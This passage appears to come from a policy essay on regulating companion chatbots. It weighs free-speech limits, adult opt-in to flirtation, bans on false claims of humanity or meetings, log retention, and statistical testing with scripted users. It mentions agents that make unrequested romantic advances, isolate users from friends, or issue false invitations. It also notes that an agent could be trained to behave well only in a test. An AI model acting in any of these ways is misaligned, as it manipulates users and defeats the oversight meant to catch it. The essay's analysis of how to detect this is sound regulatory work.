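Companies will object that restricting what a chatbot says restricts speech. In the suit over Jonathan Gavalas's death, Google has already argued that the First Amendment protects the use of expressive tools like Gemini. The objection is serious when a law bans content for adults. Love stories are legal, and a government that banned programs from writing them on request would be deciding what its citizens may read.

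A law about who starts a romantic exchange is easier to defend under the First Amendment, since the agent can still say anything to an adult who asks. But the law depends on content, because an official has to read a message to decide whether it is romantic, and American courts are generally wary of such laws. A company's own rule doesn't raise this problem, because the First Amendment limits the government, not private companies like OpenAI.

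Laws against false invitations are easier to justify than laws against flirtation. Governments have long punished sellers whose lies cost customers money or put them in danger, and few people would call this censorship. Legislators who want to protect adults should therefore start with chatbots that claim to be human or promise to meet users. They could leave flirtation to company rules and user settings, at least until someone has measured how much harm it does.

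### Adult choice

Some adults want an agent that makes the first move, and a strict rule would deny them one. This is a fair objection to OpenAI's rule as written, because no user or developer can change it. OpenAI could address this by stating that flirtation isn't "proactive" once an adult has turned it on. The ban on turning people against their friends should remain impossible for users or developers to change, because it protects the user's ability to reconsider.

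The complaint is weaker against rules on meetings. Nobody can meet an agent in person, so a ban on sincere invitations takes away only the false belief that such a meeting is possible. An adult can still choose to play out a rendezvous in a story.

### Proving who started

It can be difficult to tell from chat logs, such as those in section 5, whether the user or the agent escalated the relationship. A company, which holds the logs, could therefore blame the user for nearly any romance.

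A law could require companies to keep those logs and a record of which settings were on. The user could then show that she had never asked for a romance. But this would mean storing people's most intimate conversations for years, and the longer a company keeps them, the more chances someone has to steal or misuse them. The company could limit the risk by keeping only the settings and the few messages around the first intimate step, though software would have to identify that step correctly.

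A regulator doesn't have to settle individual cases, however. It can test the product with scripted users who give the agent no reason to flirt. If an agent makes no advance in 300 such conversations, the regulator can be about 95% confident that it does so in fewer than 1% of them, because

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A rate just under 1% would mean almost 10,000 unrequested advances a day on a service with a million similar conversations a day. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations, which a regulator could run cheaply with simulated users. The scripts would have to vary, and the company should not see them in advance, because it could then train the agent to behave well only in the test.

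Connecticut's test is based on what a bot can do, so it avoids the problem of proving who started an exchange. But it would be too broad for adults, because almost any language model can declare its love if someone asks it to. Nobody needs to prove who suggested meeting in person, because the agent can't turn up either way.
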